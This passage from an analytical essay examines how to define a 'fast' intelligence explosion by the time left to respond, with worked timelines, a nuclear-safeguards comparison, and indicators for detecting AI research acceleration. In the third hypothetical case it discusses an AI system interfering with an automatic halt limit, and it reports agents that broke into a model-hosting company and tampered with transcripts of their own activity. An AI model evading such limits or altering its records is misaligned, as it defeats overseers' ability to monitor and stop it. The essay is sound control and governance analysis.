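Kokotajlo quotes Ord making the same point about catastrophes in general. The effects of climate change, for example, can come long after the last chance to prevent them, so Ord recommends focusing on the "time of action" rather than the date of the event.

In the persuasion example, if public debate breaks down before AI does much AI research, the point of no return comes before the onset. The time from onset to point of no return is then negative, so even an observer who detects the explosion on its first day has no time left to respond, and only action before the onset could have helped.

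The date of the point of no return also depends on who is acting. In the example of the isolated system, safety researchers can no longer persuade the other groups, but a government that controls the supply of chips might still stop those groups. Kokotajlo's definition concerns one community with limited means, so it could give an earlier date than a definition written for a powerful state.

Even for the same observer, an explosion can be fast relative to one measure and not another. Suppose the government of 2031 sees the evidence on 1 July and has four months to act. It can order the laboratory to stop a training run within two weeks, so the explosion is not fast relative to that measure. It is fast relative to setting up a public institute able to examine the systems, which takes 18 months. For the institute to be ready by 1 November 2031, the government would have had to start in May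 2030, eight months before the explosion began.

The point of no return can also come after development ends. An AI system might go from human level to far beyond it in a week, then stay for a year in a single data centre with no outside connections and a working off switch. If its owners notice on the last day of that week, they have about a year to respond. Bostrom's classes would still count this as a fast takeoff, which would be justified if the owners were wrong about the switch, because they could then have much less time than they thought.

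### Four cases

Four hypothetical cases show how much the two ways of measuring speed can differ. In each case, the point of no return is the end of the explosion.

In the first case, the explosion lasts 18 months, but the government hears nothing of it for the first 15. That leaves three months to act, but the government needs four. In the second case, the explosion lasts only six months, but government inspectors work inside the laboratory and have convincing evidence on the first day. The same government then has all six months to take the four it needs.

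In the third case, an automated research system begins to improve itself on a Friday and, if left running, would surpass every human expert by the following Wednesday. The laboratory has a program that halts any run whose test scores rise by more than a set amount in a day. On Saturday the program detects such a rise and halts the run within a minute.

In the fourth case, the rise takes 20 years. After one year, everyone accepts that it is happening. Countries and companies disagree about what to do, and would need 25 years to reach and enforce an agreement.

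| Case | Development time | Class by Bostrom's durations | Response window | Response time | Fast for the observer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed for 15 months | 18 months | Moderate | 3 months | 4 months | Yes |
| Watched from the first day | 6 months | Moderate | 6 months | 4 months | No |
| Stopped by an automatic limit | 5 days | Fast | 4 days | 1 minute | No |
| Seen by all, agreed by none | 20 years | Slow | 19 years | 25 years | Yes |

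The first explosion takes three times as long as the second but leaves half as much time to respond. Bostrom classifies explosions by duration, which puts both in the same class. In the other two cases, classifying by the time left to respond gives the opposite result from his.

Whether the explosion is fast in the third case depends entirely on the automatic limit. If the limit fails and the managers find out on Monday, they have two days. Managers who need a week to decide are then too late, so the explosion is fast for them after all. The limit could fail because the AI system interferes with it, and a limit that relies on records the system can alter offers little protection. Chan and colleagues recount that in 2026, OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity.

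The fourth case is the hardest for the definition, because nobody would ordinarily call a 20-year process fast. It resembles Kokotajlo's example of profitable AI systems that nobody can slow down. The definition correctly identifies that people will not act in time, but the word "fast" suggests that the problem is AI rather than the 25 years of disagreement. "The explosion outruns the observer" would be clearer. Earlier warning would add at most one year to the window, and the countries need six more. They would have to agree sooner or find a measure that a few of them can take without the others.

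### The 17-month timeline with three detection dates

The 17-month calculation doesn't identify a point of no return. It ends when software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start, which isn't necessarily connected to anyone losing control. The table therefore uses two possible dates for that point: month 12, when software is 13 times as good as at the start, and month 17.

| Month of detection | Software quality (start = 1) | Pace of progress (start = 1) | Window if the point of no return is month 17 | Window if it is month 12 |
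|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 14 months | 9 months |
| 8 | 4 | 1.7 | 9 months | 4 months |
| 14 | 32 | 3.9 | 3 months | None (2 months too late) |

A government that needs six months to respond can act in time in the first two rows if it has until month 17, but only in the first row if it has until month 12. A government that needs a year can act in time only if it notices in month 3 and has until month 17. Development time, measured to the ninth doubling, is the same in all these cases.

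A response that arrives before the point of no return may still be inadequate. If a government detects the explosion in month 8 and takes six months to act, its measure takes effect in month 14. By then, the laboratory's software is eight times as good as the software officials examined when designing the measure. A rule that depends on details of the systems, such as a list of tests they must pass, could already be out of date. A limit on how much computing power a company may use for automated research would probably remain useful for longer.

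If the detection lag stays the same, a faster explosion shortens the window proportionally more than it shortens development time. Suppose that replacing human researchers with AI immediately tripled the pace, so that the ninth doubling came in under six months. With detection in month 3 and the ninth doubling as the point of no return, the window would fall from about 14 months to less than three, a fifth of its previous length, while development time would fall to a third. Detection in month 8 would come after the point of no return. The window would shrink less if faster progress were also easier to notice.

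### Measures that work without detection

One objection to the definition is that people can act before they notice an explosion. Ord lists restrictions that laws or companies could impose, including monthly limits on capability growth and enforced pauses when systems reach certain levels. Chan and colleagues suggest similar limits, and also that companies run some automated research systems only on networks with no outside connection. Such isolation protects people even when nobody suspects anything.

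The objection is correct about isolation, which needs neither detection nor a response. Isolation has to be in place at the onset and hold for as long as the danger lasts. Whether it does depends partly on development time and on how capable the system becomes, since a stronger system has more ways to get out.

A speed limit is different because it requires measuring the speed. It is a response prepared in advance, so it can take effect very quickly. It can also delay the point of no return. Suppose a rule requires every doubling of software quality in the 17-month timeline to take at least three months. The first two doublings take longer than that anyway, so the rule first slows the laboratory during the third, around month 10. The ninth doubling then comes in month 29 instead of month 17. If that doubling is the point of no return, a government that notices in month 14 has 15 months to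 respond instead of three. The laboratory would learn that something was happening as soon as it had to hold back a finished improvement.

Preparation can also shorten the response time without slowing the explosion. Chan and colleagues argue that progress would outpace normal policymaking, so governments need to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. A parliament that takes a year to pass a law can pass it before the explosion starts and let a minister invoke it within two weeks. In the case where the explosion goes unnoticed for 15 months, this would let the government handle an explosion that would otherwise be too fast.

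Some preparations are possible only before the onset. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes among these agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives, presumably because a country that already expects to win has less reason to sign. The time available for such preparations runs from today to the onset, and neither development time nor the response window measures it. The definition therefore applies only to measures that someone still has to trigger, and doesn't measure how well people have used the years before.

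### Different verdicts for different observers

Under this definition, the same explosion can be fast for a parliament and slow for a laboratory, just as the same suitcase can be too heavy for a child but not for the child's father.

One drawback of defining "fast" by the response window is that an explosion might stop counting as fast without any change in AI, for example if a parliament reformed its procedures and halved its response time. Development time and the progress multiplier are therefore better measures for forecasting how AI will develop. The response window is useful for judging whether a particular group can still act.

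The choice of observer can also make an explosion seem safer than it is. An explosion that is slow for the laboratory is safer only if the laboratory wants to intervene. A company that could stop in a day may let its whole window pass because it fears losing to a competitor. Anyone who uses the definition should choose an observer who has both the means and a reason to act, or add up the time that several observers take in sequence. If a laboratory takes two months to tell a regulator, the regulator takes three months to persuade a minister, and the minister takes one month to act, the response time is six months from when the laboratory detects the explosion.

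An observer can also respond more quickly by deciding less carefully. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. If events had moved ten times faster, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide in 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Response time should therefore mean the time an observer needs to make a reasonably good decision. If it meant the time needed to make any decision at all, almost no explosion would count as fast for a president, who can always give some order within 20 minutes.

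### Uncertain deadlines and partial evidence

Nobody will know in advance when the point of no return will come, and people may not know even afterwards, because they cannot observe what would have happened if someone had acted a month later. A definition that depends on that date might seem useless to a government that has to decide now.

The government can still use probabilities to estimate how much a delay in detection matters, even if it never learns the true date of the point of no return. Suppose it thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the date is month 10, a 50 per cent chance that it is month 14, and a 25 per cent chance that it is month 17. If it detects the explosion in month 8 and needs five months to respond, its measure takes effect in month 13 and has a 75 per cent chance of being in time. If it detects the explosion two months later, in month 10, the measure takes effect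 in month 15 and the chance falls to 25 per cent.

A more serious difficulty is that the point of no return may not be a single date. Kokotajlo concedes that people may lose their influence gradually over several years and may already be losing it. A critic of his essay objected that he treats gradual loss as an afterthought when it is what happens, and that a single date at best approximates it.

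The critic seems right for some measures. Suppose a pause has an 80 per cent chance of preventing a disaster if it starts in month 6, 50 per cent in month 10 and 10 per cent in month 15. An observer who calls it too late once the chance falls below 50 per cent will set the deadline five months earlier than one who uses 10 per cent, so the choice of threshold could determine whether the explosion counts as fast. A single date is more accurate for a measure such as switching off the only computers on which a system runs, because that works only until the system has copied itself elsewhere.

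Detection is also a matter of degree. A regulator may think an explosion 30 per cent likely in month 5 and 90 per cent likely in month 12. Which month counts as the moment of detection depends on the response, because drastic measures require more evidence than mild ones. A 30 per cent chance easily justifies asking a laboratory for its figures, but probably does not justify closing its data centres. If the point of no return is month 17, the regulator has 12 months to obtain the figures and five months to close the data centres. A government that wants more time for drastic measures can get better evidence sooner, or agree beforehand to act on weaker evidence and accept that it will sometimes be wrong.

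### Safety work instead of days

*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports an objection to measuring takeoff in calendar time. On this view, a better measure is the work people need to do to align AI systems, which means making them pursue the aims people intend, although this work is harder to measure. Whether a year or a decade is long enough depends on how many of the important safety problems researchers solve in that time.

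The response-window definition can accommodate this, because the work needed determines the response time. Suppose a laboratory has 40 safety researchers and needs 60 researcher-years of safety work before it can continue safely. The work would take 18 months, or a little under four months if AI tools made the researchers five times as productive. A seven-month window would therefore be long enough with the tools but too short without them.

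The calculation depends on the tools speeding up all of the work. Chan and colleagues warn that nobody yet knows how to use AI systems reliably to oversee other AI systems. If a quarter of the 60 researcher-years is checks that only people can do, the 40 researchers need 4.5 months for the checks and another 2.7 months for the rest with the tools. The total is just over seven months, so they miss the deadline.

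Outside the laboratory, some responses will speed up much less than the threats do. Chan and colleagues contrast computer security with biology. Attacking software and repairing it are both digital tasks, so AI might speed them up equally, though organisations still take time to install repairs. In biology, AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

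Political decisions have the same problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century of ordinary progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Many institutions also run on fixed schedules, such as annual budgets and elections every four years, so calendar time remains the right measure for them. A definition based only on safety research would leave out this difficulty.

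### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

Nuclear inspectors have long had to compare the time they need to detect a violation with the time left to stop it. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not secretly take civilian nuclear material to make weapons. Its 2022 safeguards glossary estimates how long a country would need to convert different materials into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates assume a worst case in which the country already has the necessary factories, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested every other part of the bomb.

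The glossary's 2001 edition also gives the IAEA's detection goals, which are the maximum times the agency aims to take to detect that a country has diverted enough material for one nuclear weapon. Conversion time corresponds roughly to the time between the onset of an intelligence explosion and the point of no return, and the detection goal corresponds to the longest acceptable detection lag.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) | Time left if detection comes on the last day |
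|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month | None (about 3 weeks late) |
| The same materials in unused fuel or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | None (1 to 3 weeks late) |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | None (up to 2 months late) |
| Uranium that still needs enriching | 3–12 months | 1 year | None (up to 9 months late) |

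Conversion time leaves out transport and final assembly, so the true deadlines are somewhat later, but the goals still leave hardly any time for a response. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the physicist Thomas Cochran (2005) found the 7-to-10-day estimate for metal reasonable, since Los Alamos apparently took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb. He was puzzled that the detection goal was a month. He argued that both periods are far too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or even for the IAEA's staff to write a report and its board to refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

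In the terms used for AI, the agency set the detection lag equal to the time from onset to the point of no return, which left no time to respond. The goals make more sense as a deterrent. Under the agreement that Cochran quotes, the purpose of safeguards is timely detection and also "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". A country that expects to be caught may not try, even if nobody could stop it in time.

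The agency also openly treats detection as a matter of probability. According to the 2001 glossary, its statistical checks on material aim for a 90 per cent chance of detection where it wants a high probability and 20 per cent where a low one is enough. It usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5 per cent per test. At 5 per cent, a plant that undergoes 12 independent tests a year has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A regulator that tested AI companies every month would face the same trade-off between missed accelerations and false alarms.

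The comparison with AI fails in several respects. Inspectors look for a definite quantity, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and nobody has an equivalent for the ability to do AI research. AI progress is also measured much less precisely than nuclear material, and even with nuclear material, measurement error can hide what inspectors are looking for. Cochran calculated that a large plant for reprocessing used fuel could lose enough plutonium for a weapon in about a month without the loss standing out from normal accounting errors.

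Deterrence would also work less well, because diverting nuclear material breaks a treaty, while a laboratory that automates its own research is usually doing what it told its investors it would do. Legal agreements also give nuclear inspectors access, and no body has comparable access to AI laboratories around the world. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that inspectors reached conclusions even about selected material in the five recognised nuclear powers, and about specified items in India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the main treaty.

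The most important difference is that nuclear deadlines don't change. The IAEA's table of conversion times is the same in 2022 as in 2001, so an inspection schedule that was adequate for plutonium one year is adequate the next. During an intelligence explosion, the deadlines would get shorter. An agency inspecting a laboratory once per doubling in the 17-month timeline would begin with four and a half months between visits and end with about two weeks.

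## How long it takes to recognise an acceleration from the evidence

Even if every laboratory published all its data on the day it collected them, some of the detection lag would remain, because evidence takes time to become clear. Two recent accelerations give an idea of how long this takes.

### The speed-up of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks and has an arbitrary scale. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, explains that the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that only the difference between two scores is meaningful.

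Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, found that the best score had grown 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before. According to its newsletter, the score rose by about 8 points a year before that month and about 15 afterwards. The data include a model that Google DeepMind released on 17 December 2025, and the news site Aigazine had reported the finding by 25 December, so Epoch announced the speed-up about 20 months after it began.

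Part of this delay arose because Epoch published the method behind the index only in 2025. But an observer who had the index from the start would still have waited a long time for clear evidence, because few models set records. In the second half of 2024, models set new records on only two dates, 12 September and 17 December. Secrecy explains little of the delay, because nearly all the models were public.

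The table compares most of the record scores with two alternatives to a lasting acceleration. In the first, the best score keeps rising by 8 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo, which led in early April 2024 with 127.3. In the second, the best score jumps once, with OpenAI's o1, and then rises at the old pace again.

| Record model | Release | Score | Epoch's range | If the old pace had continued | If o1 was a single jump |
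|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 May 2024 | 132.3 | 125.2–134.0 | 128.2 | – |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.4 | 130.8–138.0 | 130.7 | – |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 | 132.8 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 146.8 | 143.9–148.9 | 135.4 | 144.9 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 148.8 | 146.9–153.7 | 136.6 | 146.1 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed | 137.9 | 147.4 |
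| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 | 140.1 | 149.6 |

In May 2024 the old trend was still well within the range. In September it was just outside the range for o1-mini but inside the range for o1-preview, released the same day. By December o1 was more than nine points above the old trend, which is over a year of ordinary progress, so something had clearly changed. But a single jump still explained the scores, and it was also compatible with o3's score in April 2025. The first model whose whole range lay above what a single jump would predict was o3-pro, in June 2025, 14 months after April 2024. The margin was less than a point, though, and in October the range for GPT-5 Pro included the prediction again. In November the range for Gemini 3 Pro lay almost two points above it. An observer at the time would probably have had fewer test results for each model, and so wider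 ranges.

Even the starting date is uncertain. Epoch AI later dated the start of the faster trend to September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, appeared. It found that these models improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6. That date shortens the lag from 20 months to 15. The method in the paper that introduced the index estimates a single date at which the trend changes, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual.

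Epoch AI published a more careful test, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, in April 2026, two years after the earlier of the two dates. Epoch fitted eight curves to the early part of each data series, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity, and checked how well each predicted the later part. On three of four measures, the best description was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models starting with a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several other curves predicted the later data almost as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems, had not sped up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Two years of public evidence therefore showed that progress in mathematics and programming had accelerated, but not what shape the acceleration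 took.

A steady rise on one scale can also be an acceleration on another. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the index to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the gap between 115 and 130. Epoch also recalculates all scores when it adds models and benchmarks. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 125.8 in the data for the December 2025 analysis, but 122 in Globaia's chart of November 2026. Lowering an old score makes past progress look faster and any later acceleration look smaller.

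### How much data a change of pace requires

A simple calculation shows which of these obstacles matter most. Suppose the best score rises by 8 points a year until the pace increases to 15 points a year. A new record model appears every two months, and its score typically lies three points above or below the trend, which roughly matches Epoch's uncertainty about recent models. The observer reports an acceleration when the estimated pace exceeds the old one by two standard errors, which would happen by chance about one time in 40 if the pace had not changed.

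An observer who is sure there was no jump can recognise the acceleration after eight months. One who allows for a jump needs 14 months, because they have to estimate both its size and the new pace from the same few scores.

| Situation | Months to an alarm if a jump is impossible | Months to an alarm if a jump is possible |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 8 | 14 |
| A new record model every month | 7 | 11 |
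| Half as much scatter | 6 | 10 |
| Pace rises to 22 points a year instead of 15 | 6 | 10 |

These figures are optimistic, because the observer already knows the old pace and the date on which it changed. With many data points, the lag follows a simple rule:

*detection lag ∝ (s² / (n × d²))^(1/3)*

Here s is the scatter, n is the number of record models a year and d is the increase in pace. Because of the cube root, doubling the number of models shortens the lag by only about a fifth. Complete openness would therefore have a limited effect if it only added more scores of the same kind. Doubling the increase in pace shortens the lag by 37 per cent, but if it also halves the time to the point of no return, the observer has a smaller share of that time left after recognising the acceleration.

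An intelligence explosion may also start too gradually for this method to detect it early. If tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, each doubling adds 4.4. In month 8 of the 17-month timeline, the software would be only one point ahead of where a constant pace would have put it. It would be three points ahead in the middle of month 11 and about six in month 13, when a single model would first stand out from a scatter of three points. That leaves four months to act if the point of no return is month 17, and none if it is month 12. Detection in month 3, which would give a government up to 14 months, seems out of reach with this index.

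### A nearly complete view of one company

METR's investigation of Anthropic comes close to testing how much of the lag remains when an observer can see almost everything. METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). As quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

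METR compared progress before and after October 2025 and published its report about 13 months later, on 5 November 2026. Secrecy accounts for part of that delay. Even with the access it had, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks as a whole, METR said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Globaia reports that the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR adds other laboratories' models. That figure is more accurate if Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals, but too low if the rivals' earlier models were better tuned to these benchmarks.

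Including a few more models raised the estimate noticeably. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, whose training runs ended between July and October. Mowshowitz argues that anyone who looked only at public models could still have claimed that progress took one step up, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise did not change pace.

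That claim was reasonable when Mythos Preview appeared. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model, suggests that it belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's earlier ones. If the acceleration came only from Anthropic using more computing power than usual, later models could fall back towards the old trend. METR later said it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but by then it had several more models to examine.

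It is harder to tell whether the pace has risen once or is still rising. Globaia cites forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who wrote *AI 2027*. If the present pace holds, 2027 brings about two years of progress at the old rate, but if each gain speeds up the next, their model gives four to five years. METR's data fit both possibilities. An intelligence explosion depends on the pace continuing to rise, and recognising that requires enough scores to see the new slope itself change, not just enough to compare it with the old one.

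The observer also has to work out what caused the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's present acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. The 2024 speed-up coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. There was little evidence then that AI made researchers more productive, so anyone who took the speed-up for an intelligence explosion would probably have been wrong about its cause.

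Specialists also misjudged the size of the 2026 acceleration. Three months before the AI Futures Project analysed METR's report, even the project's most bullish forecaster had given such a pace less than a 4 per cent chance. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic with far better access than any outsider, wrote after METR's report that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

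### The share of research that AI does

Benchmark trends are slow to show an acceleration because they depend on finished models, but indicators of how a laboratory works can show it sooner. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, ranging from tests of research ability to staff numbers and the actions AI systems may take without approval. The paper stresses that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and that the metrics work best together.

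The most direct indicator is the share of research that AI does. Anthropic divides the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task. Each month, it has Claude rate how much of each task Claude did, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). Claude "leads" a task if it takes a high-level request, does most of the work and leaves a person to approve the result. The share of work that Claude led was 1 per cent in March 2026 and rose each month, to 3, 12, 14, 22 and then 26 per cent in August. No part of the work was fully automated in August.

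Such an index can show a change within weeks; Anthropic published the August figure on 17 September. But the monthly increases are uneven. The share quadrupled between April and May and then rose by only two points in June, so extrapolating from either month would have given a badly wrong forecast.

The ratings are another source of error, since a new version of Claude that rates more generously could raise the index without any change in the work. Anthropic checked Claude's ratings against those of its staff. The two agreed exactly 59 per cent of the time and to within one level 97 per cent of the time, whereas two members of staff rating the same task agreed exactly only 35 per cent of the time. This is reassuring about Claude as a rater, but less reassuring about the headline figure, because work that Claude leads is only one level away from work on which it collaborates. An error of one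 level can therefore move a task into or out of the 26 per cent.

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that a higher AI share of the work may not mean faster progress either, because AI changes which work a company does. If Claude runs a thousand checks that no person would have bothered with, its share of the work rises even though the research is no faster.

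### Tests of research ability

Tests can give a warning before AI takes over research work, because a laboratory can run them as soon as it has a new model. Chan and colleagues mention a set of tasks OpenAI uses that involve finding faults in real research. GPT-6 fails some that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. If a later model solved them all, that would be early evidence that AI could do a larger share of the debugging.

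The result would still be weak evidence of how soon research will accelerate. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that test tasks have clearer goals and shorter deadlines than real research, that answers may leak into the training data, and that results depend on the tools a model is given. Models also quickly reach the top of a test's scale, and once every new model gets full marks, the test cannot register any further acceleration. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, reached the top of all Anthropic's tests of hacking ability.

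Chan, Padarath and colleagues also suggest comparing AI systems with people and with human-AI teams on the same tasks. If AI systems working alone began to beat the teams, people would no longer be adding anything to those tasks. These comparisons are more informative than a score, but they are slower and more expensive because each round needs skilled human participants. Participants' abilities also vary, so a change in results between two rounds may come from the people rather than the AI.

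### Task time horizons

METR's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It grew from two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026. It changes with each new model, and its scale is easier to interpret than index points.

The estimate for any one model is very noisy. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a record horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours, which METR put down to limited test data. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. How much progress the model appeared to show therefore depended on the success rate used.

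The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, calculates that horizons were by then growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It says the faster pace will probably not last, because laboratories cannot keep increasing the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning.

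The most serious limitation is that METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the leading models have passed that level. Globaia gives a long-term doubling time of 129 days. At that rate, a horizon of 17 hours in early April 2026 would grow to about 54 hours by early November. At twice that rate, it would reach about 170 hours. An observer would want to know which was happening, but METR's current tasks cannot reliably distinguish the two. Longer tasks would make the indicator reliable again, but METR has to find out how long people need for them, which is slow when each attempt lasts weeks.

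### Algorithmic efficiency

A direct measure of software progress is how much less computing power a laboratory needs than a year earlier to reach the same performance. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reporting this measure for both training and running models. They expect large and sustained gains if automation speeds up the discovery of better algorithms and data.

A yearly figure is slow to show an acceleration because it combines progress from before and after the pace changed. Suppose efficiency triples each year until the pace doubles on 1 January, after which efficiency grows ninefold a year. On 1 July, the figure for the previous 12 months covers six months at each pace and shows a gain of 5.2 times, so the pace seems to have risen by half when it has doubled. A quarterly figure would show the full doubling by the end of March, but measurement errors would be much larger relative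 to the gain. The choice of benchmark can also mislead, since efficiency may rise quickly on tasks that a laboratory has trained for and slowly on others.

### Spending and the views of staff

Data on computing spending is available long before the results of that spending. If AI systems take over research, a laboratory should use more of its computing power to run them, and chips should make up a growing share of its research budget. Accountants can calculate both every month. For example, the share of OpenAI's research computing power going to internal coding increased a hundredfold.

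A laboratory's capital share can also rise for reasons other than automated research. A laboratory that spends $1 billion on researchers and $2 billion on computing power has a capital share of 67 per cent. If investors then give it another $4 billion for chips, the share rises to 86 per cent, whether it uses the chips for automated researchers or for one enormous training run. Figures on how laboratories use their chips are therefore more informative than total spending, but laboratories first have to agree on how to classify each use.

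Revenue is an even less direct indicator. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate rose, even if neither company's own rate did. A capability index can accelerate in the same way when a laboratory with a steeper trend takes the lead.

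Polling researchers on how much AI helps them takes only days, but the answers are unreliable. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence and estimated only a doubling for the company as a whole.

People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up their work or slows it down. In a 2025 METR trial, summarised in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed or forbidden at random. They thought AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, but it had increased it by 19 per cent. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to be cautious about self-reported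 speedups.

A company can also miss an acceleration by watching for the wrong event. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the risk. METR also objected that the report did not account for the possibility that progress would accelerate substantially before AI fully automated research. METR later dated the start of faster progress at Anthropic to the previous October.

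### Early alarms and false alarms

All these indicators are noisy, so a regulator that acts earlier runs a greater risk of a false alarm. Suppose it receives a monthly reading of the pace of progress relative to normal. The readings average 1 before an acceleration and 2 after it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. The table compares four rules for raising the alarm.

| Alarm after | Chance of a false alarm in a calm year | Average time to a true alarm | Chance of a true alarm within four months |
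|---|---|---|---|
| One reading above 1.5 | 87% | 1.2 months | Over 99% |
| One reading above 2 | 24% | 2 months | 94% |
| Three readings in a row above 1.5 | 3% | 4.3 months | 69% |
| Three readings in a row above 2 | About 0.01% | 14 months | 19% |

The government of 2031 had ten months from the onset to the point of no return and needed six to put a regulation into force, so it had at most four months to recognise the acceleration. The strictest detection rule would usually be too late, though it would almost never raise a false alarm. The first rule would nearly always be in time, but it would raise a false alarm in most years, and officials would soon start to ignore it.

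The rarer accelerations are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If an acceleration begins in one year out of ten, the second rule gives about two years with a false alarm for every real acceleration. The third rule gives about one such year for every three real accelerations, but a government that needs its alarm within four months would miss almost a third of them. A regulator could sensibly demand more data when the second rule triggers an alarm and start restricting automated research when the third does.

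The example assumes that each month's error is independent of the last. In practice, one unusually good model can hold the record for months, so three high readings in a row may all come from it. Mythos Preview could have set off the third rule in this way even if Anthropic's next models had returned to the old trend. Requiring records from two laboratories would prevent such false alarms, but it would miss an acceleration confined to one laboratory.

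## How secrecy inside laboratories shortens the window

An acceleration can take more than a year to show up in public scores, and longer if laboratories publish them late. The concealment period, during which only insiders have the evidence, adds to outsiders' detection lag. A laboratory can lengthen this period just by using a new model internally for two months while it finishes the safety tests for a public release.

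### What a laboratory can hide, and from whom

A single model can be subject to several kinds of secrecy. Anthropic staff got access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic published the card 42 days later, on 7 April. In the meantime, the most capable model in the company's latest risk report was the weaker Claude Opus 4.6.

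Announcing a model does not reveal how the company uses it. The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview system card* includes a passage from the card in which Anthropic wrote that it had come to use the model quite broadly, often with more permissions and less frequent human involvement than earlier models. Readers could not tell from this how many copies were running or how much of the research they were doing.

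A company can also publish scores but hide how it achieved them. Mythos Preview's improvement over earlier models exceeded the past trend, and Anthropic attributed the gains to human research rather than to AI. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people who had made the advance. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's concession that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were research-sensitive. Outsiders therefore had to trust the company about the cause, and could not tell for themselves whether the jump in scores was the start of an intelligence explosion or the result of one good idea.

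Companies can also keep the scores themselves secret. In METR's report on Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A small group might even hide an entire project from its colleagues. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model and begin to use it for their own ends.

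Secrecy can keep some groups from learning about a model for longer than others. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, and used their results in its risk assessment, so some officials knew about the model before the public did. Anthropic also let its technical staff read the passages it had removed from its public risk report on the model, and planned to show them to some external reviewers. A company that wants to keep a model secret from its rivals must also keep it secret from the public, but it can still tell the government.

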